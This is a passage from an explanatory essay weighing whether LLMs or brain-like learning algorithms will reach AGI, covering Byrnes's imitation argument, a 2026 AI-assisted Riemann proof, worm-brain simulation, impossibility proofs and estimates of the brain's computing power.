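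Another disagreement concerns how a machine would acquire a new skill, such as running a restaurant. Byrnes thinks people who expect LLMs to become AGI would picture a research project, in which other AIs collect emails and files from successful restaurant owners or build a simulated restaurant for practice. Human owners don't prepare like that. They just start and figure it out, and Byrnes expects AGI to do the same. One of his critics replied that the distinction isn't important, because either way some process ends with an AI that can run the restaurant. That reply works if the preparation is easy and always possible, which Byrnes doubts because the necessary records don't exist for some jobs.

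### How much of an LLM's skill is imitation

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that LLMs would not reach superintelligence with any amount of further training or added tools, "not soon, not ever". He didn't argue for this at the time, but gave part of the argument in August 2026 in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. In 2025 he also expected that if LLMs helped people find a method that could reach superintelligence, they would serve as research tools, like Google or PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks.

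After imitation, which for Byrnes includes training on expert examples, models are trained on problems whose answers a computer can check. This later stage is known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In the August post, Byrnes treats it as a big factor, but imitation as a far bigger one.

Byrnes's theoretical reason is that reinforcement learning provides much less information than text prediction. A network that predicts text gets feedback on every word. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard problem may run to thousands of words and receive only a verdict of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit. Byrnes estimates that if reinforcement learning used half the computing power, it might still supply only 0.01% of the information the model gets from training.

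He illustrates this with a made-up task. A random network would succeed with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. If every doubling of the chance of success counts as one bit, the two contributions are:

imitation: log₂(10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

reinforcement learning: log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

This way of counting attributes nearly all the gain to an improvement that leaves the model failing 999 times in 1,000. One reader also objected that some bits matter much more than others. It takes bits to store which pastry a bakery is famous for, while a better general habit of reasoning might take very few and be worth a great deal. Byrnes largely agreed. So the calculation supports his claim about where an LLM's information comes from, but it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning could eventually improve one.

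He also cites experiments. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that, given up to about a thousand attempts, models without reinforcement learning could generally solve the same problems as models with it. That would mean reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. But Liu and colleagues reported the same year that prolonged reinforcement learning let models solve problems the original models never solved.

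Byrnes suspects that these were problems with many steps. Suppose a solution takes 20 correct steps in a row and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, or practically never. If training raises that 10% to 95%, the model will succeed about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). It can now do something it couldn't do before, though Byrnes wouldn't call this a new way of solving the problem. Long proofs also require many correct steps in a row. Byrnes warns that the experiments he relies on used older and weaker models than the leading companies have.

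His last piece of evidence is that the reasoning LLMs write out before they answer is still mostly readable. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so reinforcement learning does nothing to keep the reasoning in plain language. If it had transformed these models, Byrnes would expect their reasoning to have drifted towards gibberish. A reader replied that mathematicians have new insights and still write them down in familiar words. Byrnes accepted that LLMs can pick up some new concepts without becoming unreadable. But he argued that a teenager starting number theory couldn't follow the notes she will write after years of advanced study, and that reinforcement learning has not yet changed LLMs nearly that much.

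### Learning after the training ends

*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, March 2026) argues that imitation has a further limit. Byrnes imagines training a transformer to imitate another program while that program learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights, as they do with an LLM before releasing it. The transformer may play like a beginner or like an expert. But the other program went from beginner to expert by changing its own weights a million times, and Byrnes doubts that a network with fixed weights can reproduce that process.

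Byrnes applies this to a man called Joe. He thinks an LLM can imitate Joe as he is today, or after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics. But he thinks it can't imitate the learning itself, so it couldn't imitate Joe after years of work on a new field that appears nowhere in the training data. Byrnes doesn't think longer inputs or better note-taking would help, because no set of notes can turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert.

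In a larger thought experiment, Byrnes imagines sealing a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" (a popular description of what AI companies hope to build) off from the world for the equivalent of a hundred years. He thinks human geniuses would emerge with new sciences and new schools of philosophy, but LLMs with frozen weights would not.

The argument applies to imitation with frozen weights, but engineers can let the weights change. One reader pointed to a method the company Sakana published in February 2026 that quickly turns a document into changes to an LLM's weights. Byrnes replied that this isn't what he means by continual learning, which has to build new ways of understanding on top of earlier ones for as long as it runs. He also says the March argument doesn't prove that LLMs can't scale to superintelligence. That depends on whether someone can add such a process to an LLM, which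 he doubts for reasons he doesn't give there.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that certain zeros of a function, which determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from a smooth estimate, all lie on a single line. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that a week before the proof arrived, forecasters still expected it around 2035. He argued that earlier results might have come from AI solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that people had for decades named this problem in advance as a warning sign.

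Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independently written checkers had accepted it. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November.

The proof overturns Byrnes's 2025 claim that existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for LLMs, beyond which it was unclear how to make them much better. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude did not copy the proof from anyone. The comparison with Google and PyTorch also looks wrong for mathematics. Alpöge steered the work for months and found the setting in which the main ideas might apply, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He singles out Claude's suggestion to chain together a known construction,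 the theta lift, about √X times when counting primes up to a number X. A mathematician might have thought of using a few.

Byrnes's account of imitation holds up better. In August he predicted that LLMs would do best in areas with plenty of human concepts to learn from and results that a computer can check, and number theory written in Lean has both. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. An LLM that had absorbed all of that and learned to combine it very reliably might find such a proof without inventing a new field.

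Before the proof appeared, Byrnes had offered a way to tell the difference. He wrote that mathematicians who study results from LLMs can quickly fit those results into ideas they already have. He was thinking mainly of the unit distance problem, which is about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. By contrast, AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72 hours of training, with no human games to imitate.

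The Riemann proof doesn't yet fit either description. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that still assumes thirteen intermediate statements. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that distilling the ideas will take years. The difficulty may come mostly from the way the proof is written, since the shorter version cut its length by a factor of more than 200 in five days. The proof would be stronger evidence against Byrnes if mathematicians found new concepts in it and began to build further theory on them.

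Other results from 2026 make it less likely that the proof was a fluke. In March, Willison (2026) quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had spent several weeks on an open problem before learning that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, and according to Torres most of them took a single prompt each, so they needed much less guidance than Alpöge gave. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes more results from November, including solutions to combinatorics problems, some of them from a 16-year-old who ran her own AI system on a laptop. It adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

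### Longer tasks and the billion-dollar company

That last observation bears on Byrnes's test of building a billion-dollar company unaided. *Foom & Doom 1* explained what current AI lacked by imagining people who were like the AIs of 2025. They could do narrow parts of running a company, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the larger project together. Alpöge filled that role for the Riemann proof, choosing the problem and guiding the approach. For most of OpenAI's 377 results, people did little more than ask the question.

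The tasks that AI completes between such interventions are getting longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

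One person working full-time for five years works about 10,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 10,000 takes eight to nine doublings, or about two and a half years at the present rate. Someone who expects LLMs to become AGI can therefore accept that today's LLMs are far from passing Byrnes's test and still expect LLMs to pass it fairly soon.

The calculation assumes that the trend will continue and that success on METR's tasks carries over to running a company. Byrnes would question the second assumption, because business offers plenty of human examples to imitate but few quick and reliable checks. A proof checker can test any number of attempts, but a company may wait years to learn whether it chose the right product, and it can't go back and try again a thousand times. Byrnes also concedes that he struggles to turn his belief about what LLMs lack into firm predictions. He is confident that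 they won't develop science centuries beyond our own and settle the galaxy, but he is much less sure about smaller feats.

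## The case that the brain will not be matched soon, or at all

Byrnes and the people who expect LLMs to become AGI agree that some software can match the brain. The third camp doubts that it can, or that it will soon. Its arguments are based on the brain's complexity, on mathematical proofs, and on the claim that matching the brain requires a body, a society or living cells.

### A worm with 302 neurons

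People who think brains are too complicated to match often point to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since at least 1986, and the forum post *Whole Brain Emulation* notes that computers have been powerful enough to simulate that many cells for at least as long. Yet nobody has a simulated worm that does what a real one does, including feeding, mating and fleeing.

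Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes an early attempt in which researchers used machine learning to find values for each neuron that made the simulated worm react to a poke as a real worm would. A model fitted this way can produce the right reaction without working as the worm's brain does. In 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili announced a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain, and he later helped found the OpenWorm project. OpenWorm's *Modeling Phase Roadmap* lists as already achieved a simulation of 15 milliseconds of crawling, with all 302 neurons joined to a body of about 100,000 particles.

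A team in Beijing published a more complete simulation in 2024, in which the worm senses its surroundings and its movements change what it senses next. But the model has only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026). *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* (2025) adds that this simulated worm can only zigzag forward and doesn't learn. The same essay notes that about every five years, somebody predicts a full simulation within the next decade. The difficulty of simulating 302 neurons makes simulating the human brain's 100 billion look hopeless.

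Much of the difficulty of matching the brain comes from missing measurements. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each connection acts. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small molecules that can change how other neurons behave without passing through a synapse. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) found that no simulation accounted for them, and that laboratories had collected their data piecemeal and in different formats. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025) explains that these molecules are especially hard to record. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* says the existing recordings are too small for a model of the whole worm. In October 2026, *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) still listed incomplete biological data as one of the main barriers to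 simulating nervous systems.

Anyone simulating a particular worm has to get these details right, because the aim is to reproduce them. Someone looking for a learning method can ignore many of them, just as an engineer can train a network to recognise dogs without knowing what any of its weights does. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a simulated human brain a few decades away, but that estimate is for a model that behaves as it does for the same reasons as a real brain, not for a learning method.

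The worm is also a poor model for the cortex. Its few neurons vary widely, so understanding one may help little with the next, whereas Chen and Macosko found that the cortex mostly repeats a small set of cell types. In that respect the worm's nervous system looks more like a brainstem. Someone could plausibly work out how the cortex learns while parts of the worm are still not understood.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because worms do learn. Byrnes expects people to work out the human cortex's learning method well enough to run it as software, but nobody has yet done that for the complete learning method of any animal, however small.

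Some researchers suspect a deeper obstacle than missing data. Ozkirli (2025) argues in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* that complexity may make it impossible to explain behaviour in terms of brain measurements. *Intractability in cognitive science* (2025) summarises a related proof by Patricia Rich and colleagues. They imagine a scientist who knows a good deal about a system's inner workings and behaviour, and tries to infer the process that explains them. They prove that this problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows out of all proportion to its size.

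Such proofs concern the general problem, and particular cases of a hard problem can be easy. Unlike Dr Conjectura, an engineer can also run a candidate method and see whether it learns. The method only has to work, even if the brain does something slightly different. So these results count more against copying the brain from data than against reinventing its method, and Byrnes's definition allows either.

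Researchers have long tried and failed to explain the cortex, and that is still a reason to expect slow progress, especially since testing a candidate method may require a long and expensive training run.

### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think that more time will not help. In their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning roughly as follows:

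1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
4. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that predicts its behaviour.

It follows that nobody can engineer human-level intelligence. "Complex" here describes a system that can't be averaged over time or space without losing information, and whose next step depends on a long history instead of just the last step or two. Landgrebe and Smith think any approximation of such a system will drift away from it exponentially fast. They regard turbulence as one of the simplest examples of such a system.

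Conversation shows why somemight believe that computers will not match the brain. What a person says next depends on shared knowledge, everything said so far and intentions formed in the moment. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no collection of past conversations could be an adequate sample of future ones.

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, distinguishes between not having a suitable mathematical method and such a method being impossible. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that it is impossible, but their evidence is mostly that nobody has one. Rapaport contrasts their argument with the halting problem, the task of deciding for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. No algorithm can do this, because assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction. They support their claim that new mathematics won't help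 partly with the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, to which Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

He also questions whether AGI needs such an exact model. People get by with partial and often mistaken models of the world. They miss puns, freeze in emergencies and crash cars. A self-driving car would be an improvement if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. There is also no standard human brain to emulate. Human abilities cover a range, and a machine only has to fall within that range.

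I think a program could produce realistic behaviour here without being able to predict it. A weather program can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon six months from now, but it can generate realistic weather. Similarly, a program might converse as well as Joe without being able to predict his next sentence. As Rapaport points out, people also build things they can't fully analyse, including steam engines and computers, which are Landgrebe and Smith's own examples.

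Landgrebe and Smith's claim about language has fared badly. They considered mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and thought nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he agreed that it didn't understand what it was saying. LLMs have improved a great deal since then. Landgrebe and Smith may still be right that nobody will ever predict a particular person exactly, which would matter for copying a person but isn't required for a learning algorithm.

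### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer what Landgrebe and Smith lack, a formal proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning and has ideal conditions. Her records of what people do in different situations contain no errors, and she can draw as many samples as she has time for. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The proof also grants that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. Ingenia only has to find one that fits in her computer's memory.

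The standard she has to meet is very low. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours in a situation and people might show any of 5 of them. A program that picks at random will look human 5% of the time, and hers has to do slightly better:

probability of a human-like behaviour ≥ (number of human-like behaviours ÷ number of possible behaviours) + ε(n)

Here n is the length in bits of a situation's description. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Her method doesn't have to work every time, and its chance of success can shrink at a similar rate. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no method can meet this standard in a practical amount of time once situations are as complicated as real ones.

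The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You are given sample questions with their yes-or-no answers, and promised that either some small, fast program answers every question correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. Work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that no efficient method can do this reliably.

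Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. You could give it the puzzle's samples, treating the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours, and test the program it produced on fresh samples. You would repeat this enough times and pick the best program. If that program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, there probably isn't one. Her method would therefore solve a puzzle that no efficient method can solve, so she can't have such a method.

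Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the step that replaces human behaviour with the puzzle's samples. The proof works only if Ingenia's method can learn from any data that an efficient process could generate, including data scrambled by a cryptographic code. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes people react to have regular structure. A method could therefore learn human behaviour but fail on the puzzle, and the proof would not reach a contradiction.

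Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that computers can already learn. Every step still holds if "behave like a person" is replaced with "recognise the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs that deep networks learned to classify years ago. The same reasoning would even make it intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. Networks succeed with photographs partly because their design favours the kinds of pattern that photographs contain. Engineers call this built-in tendency an inductive bias, and the right one can make an otherwise intractable search manageable.

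Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and a demonstration that behaviour of that kind is hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts one possible argument for this, that people can carry out any algorithm and their behaviour must therefore include some unlearnable patterns. He points out that people have limited working memory and use pen and paper for long procedures, and a record that included the written steps would be easier to learn from. People may also mostly follow algorithms that someone has already published. He says he hasn't proved the opposite claim, that human behaviour is learnable.

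Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that speak. If producing such creatures were computationally intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or most computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. This doesn't quite address the problem van Rooij and colleagues describe, which involves learning from records of human behaviour, because evolution had no such records. Children are a closer case, since they learn to behave like people within a few years, presumably with the help of inherited inductive biases.

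The theorem therefore doesn't show that human-like AI is out of reach. Even a repaired version would concern whether an AI resembles people, whereas Byrnes's AGI could run a company in ways no person would. Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to individual abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving, but an LLM that finds a proof has solved the problem whether or not it thinks like a mathematician.

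Van Rooij and Guest's warning to psychologists is better supported. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they criticise AI researchers' history of mistaking artefacts for theories of the mind. Studies that match LLMs to brain recordings make it easy to repeat that mistake.

### Bodies, childhoods and societies

Critics who stress embodiment think that a learning algorithm on a chip would lack most of what makes a brain capable, because people become intelligent while moving around, handling things and living with other people. The Hinternet's *AGI Is Impossible* gives the example of Aaryan Shukla, a boy who won a world competition for adding four-digit numbers quickly. He was full of nerves and joy, and the essay argues that his performance had at least as much to do with his hormones as with his neurons. It adds that people were building their intelligence into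 their surroundings long before computers, in Roman aqueducts and in the parts of the Amazon rainforest that they shaped over millennia.

A pocket calculator has no hormones and adds faster than Shukla, so arithmetic doesn't depend on them. But excitement may well have kept him practising, and a program that learns for years would also need something to keep it learning. In Byrnes's scheme this is the reward function. It might be hard to write, because its programmers would have to work out which of the body's many signals matter for learning, but it wouldn't require glands.

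Engineers can also give a program a body, as a robot or inside a simulated world. The body probably doesn't have to be human, because people born without arms or legs grow up able to talk, reason and plan. But those people do have senses and others who look after them, which are harder to do without.

The argument from culture is harder to answer. Achievements such as founding a billion-dollar company depend on living among other people. LLMs have absorbed a great deal of culture from text, but people learn many skills and manners by taking part. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that machines will never have human social and ethical abilities. Rapaport responds with Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion to raise a machine from "childhood" among people, but accepts that this would require a new theory of how such learning works.

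Raising a machine with a body and a society would also be slow. A simulated world can run faster than the real one, but human companions can't be sped up, and robots break. The first few designs would probably fail, perhaps only after years of upbringing. But a program has to grow up successfully only once, because its owners can then copy it. The need for a body and a society is a good reason to expect AGI to cost more and arrive later, but it doesn't rule AGI out, because machines can have bodies and company.

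### Living tissue

Landgrebe and Smith also argue in their book from the fact that machines contain no living cells. A machine can't make the energy-carrying molecules that an organism needs to survive and reproduce. To give it that ability, engineers would have to recreate the organism's working parts, which they think is impossible because each part is itself a complex system.

Rapaport answers that an imitation can sometimes be the real thing, especially when it involves information. A simulated adding machine produces real sums, for example, though a simulated stomach doesn't digest food. If thinking is more like adding than digesting, a program could think without being alive. Someone who disagrees has to name something that living cells contribute to thinking and that software can't supply. A program can calculate the effects of chemical signals, which are an obvious candidate, though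 doing so takes some computing power.

This reply also does not require the brain to be a computer. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley* doubts that any general theory of computation will apply to the brain, but sees no reason to deny that people can build computer models that calculate the functions scientists use to describe it, such as a mathematical filter that picks out edges in an image.

Many arguments about living tissue are really about consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness may depend on being alive, particularly on how an organism regulates its own body. He treats intelligence separately. If he is right, a brain-like algorithm might feel nothing, which would affect how people should treat it, but it could still design rockets and run companies. LLMs already write software and prove theorems without a metabolism. Some other ability, such as pursuing a goal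 for decades, might turn out to need living cells, but nobody has yet shown why.

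## What hardware it would need

Estimates of the computer that would be needed to run the brain's learning method as software range from a gaming PC to something larger than any existing computer. The size needed affects who could build brain-like AGI, and so how easily governments could regulate it. It depends on how many operations the computer must perform each second and how much memory it must have. People who nearly agree about the operations can still differ by a factor of a thousand about the memory.

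### Counting the brain's operations

Engineers usually measure the speed of AI hardware in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications and similar steps it performs each second. We can ask how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same tasks as a brain, even though a brain doesn't work in such steps. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways to estimate this number and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts.

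One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to start with a part whose job engineers can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a billion calculations a second would do the work of the retina, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, because the rest of the brain may be quite unlike the retina. Physics sets an upper limit, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Anders Sandberg calculated that the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations a second. The research group AI Impacts compared how fast brains and computers pass signals around and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though Carlsmith didn't check the result closely.

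He relies most on counting the brain's signals directly, which he calls the mechanistic method:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

Most estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. The average firing rate is lower than people often assume. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but firing uses a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons averaging 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes also tend to pick up the busiest cells, so recordings can overstate the average. Carlsmith therefore uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.

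In the simplest account, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A program can do that with one addition. Real synapses are more complicated because their channels open and close over some 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for modeling this, and Carlsmith uses an upper figure of 100 to allow for anything else he may be missing.

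low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

high end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The program also has to work out when each neuron fires. Updating a simple model of each of the brain's about 10¹¹ neurons every millisecond, at 5 to 13 FLOP per update, would take roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Both figures are more or less within the range. Updating every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would be outside it, with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second even before counting the FLOP each one takes.

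Carlsmith's median estimate for the kind of model he has in mind is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that this is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that matching it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He is a philosopher by training and calls the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations. The experts disagreed partly because some started from a simple model that had worked and asked for evidence that neurons do anything more, while others started from the full complexity of the cell and asked for evidence that a model could leave any of it out. Nobody can yet record all of a neuron's inputs at once, so it is hard to show that either group is wrong.

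The estimates also don't establish the minimum hardware needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when you know of only one like it. You can count the bricks in the existing bridge to learn how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Byrnes's lower estimate

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from Carlsmith's sum and arrives at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which he calls a very conservative upper bound. His estimate is for an AGI as good at inventing science and technology as the mathematician John von Neumann, but he also assumes that programmers have had about three years to make it efficient.

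He thinks 10¹⁴ is a much better guess than 10¹⁵ for the number of synapses, because the larger figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from a calculation that treats every neuron like the large, richly connected cells of the cortex. He also prefers 0.1 spikes a second to 1, since the neurons that fire fastest are small and have relatively few of the synapses. He allows one FLOP per spike instead of up to 100. He cites a proposal that the branches of a cortical neuron mostly compute simple ANDs and ORs, which would take much less than one FLOP per spike, although he suspects they do other things too.

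These changes alone bring the total down to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. Byrnes then divides by perhaps another 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly without simulating neurons. He admits he gives no justification for that number. It works as a safety margin, because if a spike really takes 100 FLOP, a hundredfold reduction elsewhere brings the total back to where it was.

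Brain-like algorithms might need even less hardware, because the brain didn't evolve to do science. Byrnes quotes Christiano's observation that a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play chess better than any person. AlphaZero's network probably has fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought that something as smart as a crow, but designed for engineering, might conceivably beat people at it. Byrnes doesn't count on a reduction that large. He also rejects the opposite view, that the brain has so much machinery fine-tuned by evolution that programmers will take a long time to match its efficiency.

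A gaming PC from January 2023 with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about what Byrnes estimated was needed. He put the chance that such a PC could run human-level AGI at human speed at 75%, and said in June 2024 that he still roughly believed this. Few people gave estimates as low as his. When he wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though that was for an easier test of human-level ability.

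### A neuron that takes a deep network to imitate

One FLOP per spike looks far too low if a single neuron is itself a complicated computer. The best-known evidence that neurons are this complicated is *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, by Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020). They simulated in detail a large neuron from the touch area of a rat's cortex, sent random patterns of spikes to its synapses, and trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire.

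An artificial network with one hidden unit was enough to imitate the simplest textbook neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. A thorough search of ordinary fully connected networks found none that could imitate the realistic neuron. A network designed to find patterns over time, with seven layers of 128 channels each, could. Given one moment when the neuron fired and one when it didn't, this network would assign a higher probability of firing to the first about 99% of the time. The 2021 journal version gives the number of layers needed as five to eight.

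Beniaguev and colleagues traced most of the complexity to NMDA receptors, a type of channel at the synapse. How strongly these receptors respond depends on the local voltage, which neighbouring synapses affect, and their response lasts tens of milliseconds. Inputs to the same branch can therefore strengthen one another instead of simply adding up.

Their network had about 10 million weights. If a program uses each weight once every millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, then imitating every neuron in the brain this way would take:

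10⁷ weights × 2 FLOP × 1,000 steps per second × 10¹¹ neurons = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

That is two million times Carlsmith's median, but much of that computation came from using the wrong sort of network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit more like a neuron, with internal memories that fade at different rates. It needed about 20 of these memories to match the same simulated cell closely. With 53,000 adjustable numbers, the basic version did about as well as the earlier network. A version that first added up neighbouring inputs, as a neuron's branches might, needed only 8,000. Repeating the calculation with 8,000 gives 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ for the roughly 20 billion neurons of the cortex alone.

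Both studies imitated the same cell, so the drop of more than a thousandfold shows how much such figures depend on the model used to imitate it. Even the lower figure is above Carlsmith's range, but it measures the computation needed to predict every spike, which a learning algorithm may not have to do. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes experiments that come closer to testing what a learning algorithm needs. The researchers build whole networks out of the compact units and vary the number of memories in each unit separately from the number of units. Such experiments can show when complicated neurons help a network do its job, and when a larger number of simple ones would do as well.

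### Simulating a machine and doing its job

Byrnes expects large computational savings mainly because simulating a machine's parts usually takes far more work than doing what the machine does. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps. It could also get the same answer by simulating a pocket calculator's chip transistor by transistor, but it would then have to keep track of thousands of components.

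He found a real example in old video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer who tried to reproduce its behaviour perfectly struggled to run games at full speed on a modern 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Yet emulators that were merely good enough had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, sometimes with patches for particular games. Another project simulates very old games transistor by transistor, and in 2011 the fastest PCs still couldn't run *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed that way.

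Estimates for the brain vary in the same way. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's figures, which Carlsmith reviews, range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of how groups of neurons behave to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that tracks individual molecules. A learning program, unlike a copy of a particular person, may need little of that detail.

However, the programmers who wrote the fast emulators knew what the console was supposed to do, so they could tell which details to skip. Nobody knows that about the cortex. Engineers also design chips so that the details of the transistors don't affect the program, but there was no evolutionary pressure to separate the brain's levels so neatly. The interactions between neighbouring synapses might be a side effect of building a computer out of cells, or essential to how the brain learns. The analogy makes large savings plausible but doesn't show how large they are.

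### What one upbringing would cost

The figures so far are for running a program that has already learned. To estimate the cost of training one, suppose it needs as much experience as a person gets in 20 years, or about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds:

6.3 × 10⁸ seconds × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP

OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, mostly in 2022, which is some 300 times more. An H100, an Nvidia chip made for data centres, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Ten of them at full use would do 10¹⁶, a hundred times Byrnes's figure for the brain, and would get through the 20 years in about 73 days. Other assumptions about the brain give very different results:

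| FLOP/s to match the brain | FLOP for 20 years | Compared with GPT-4 | Ten H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes) | 6 × 10²² | about 300 times less | 73 days | 18 hours |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's median) | 6 × 10²³ | about 30 times less | 2 years | 1 week |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 6 × 10²⁵ | about 3 times more | 200 years | 2 years |

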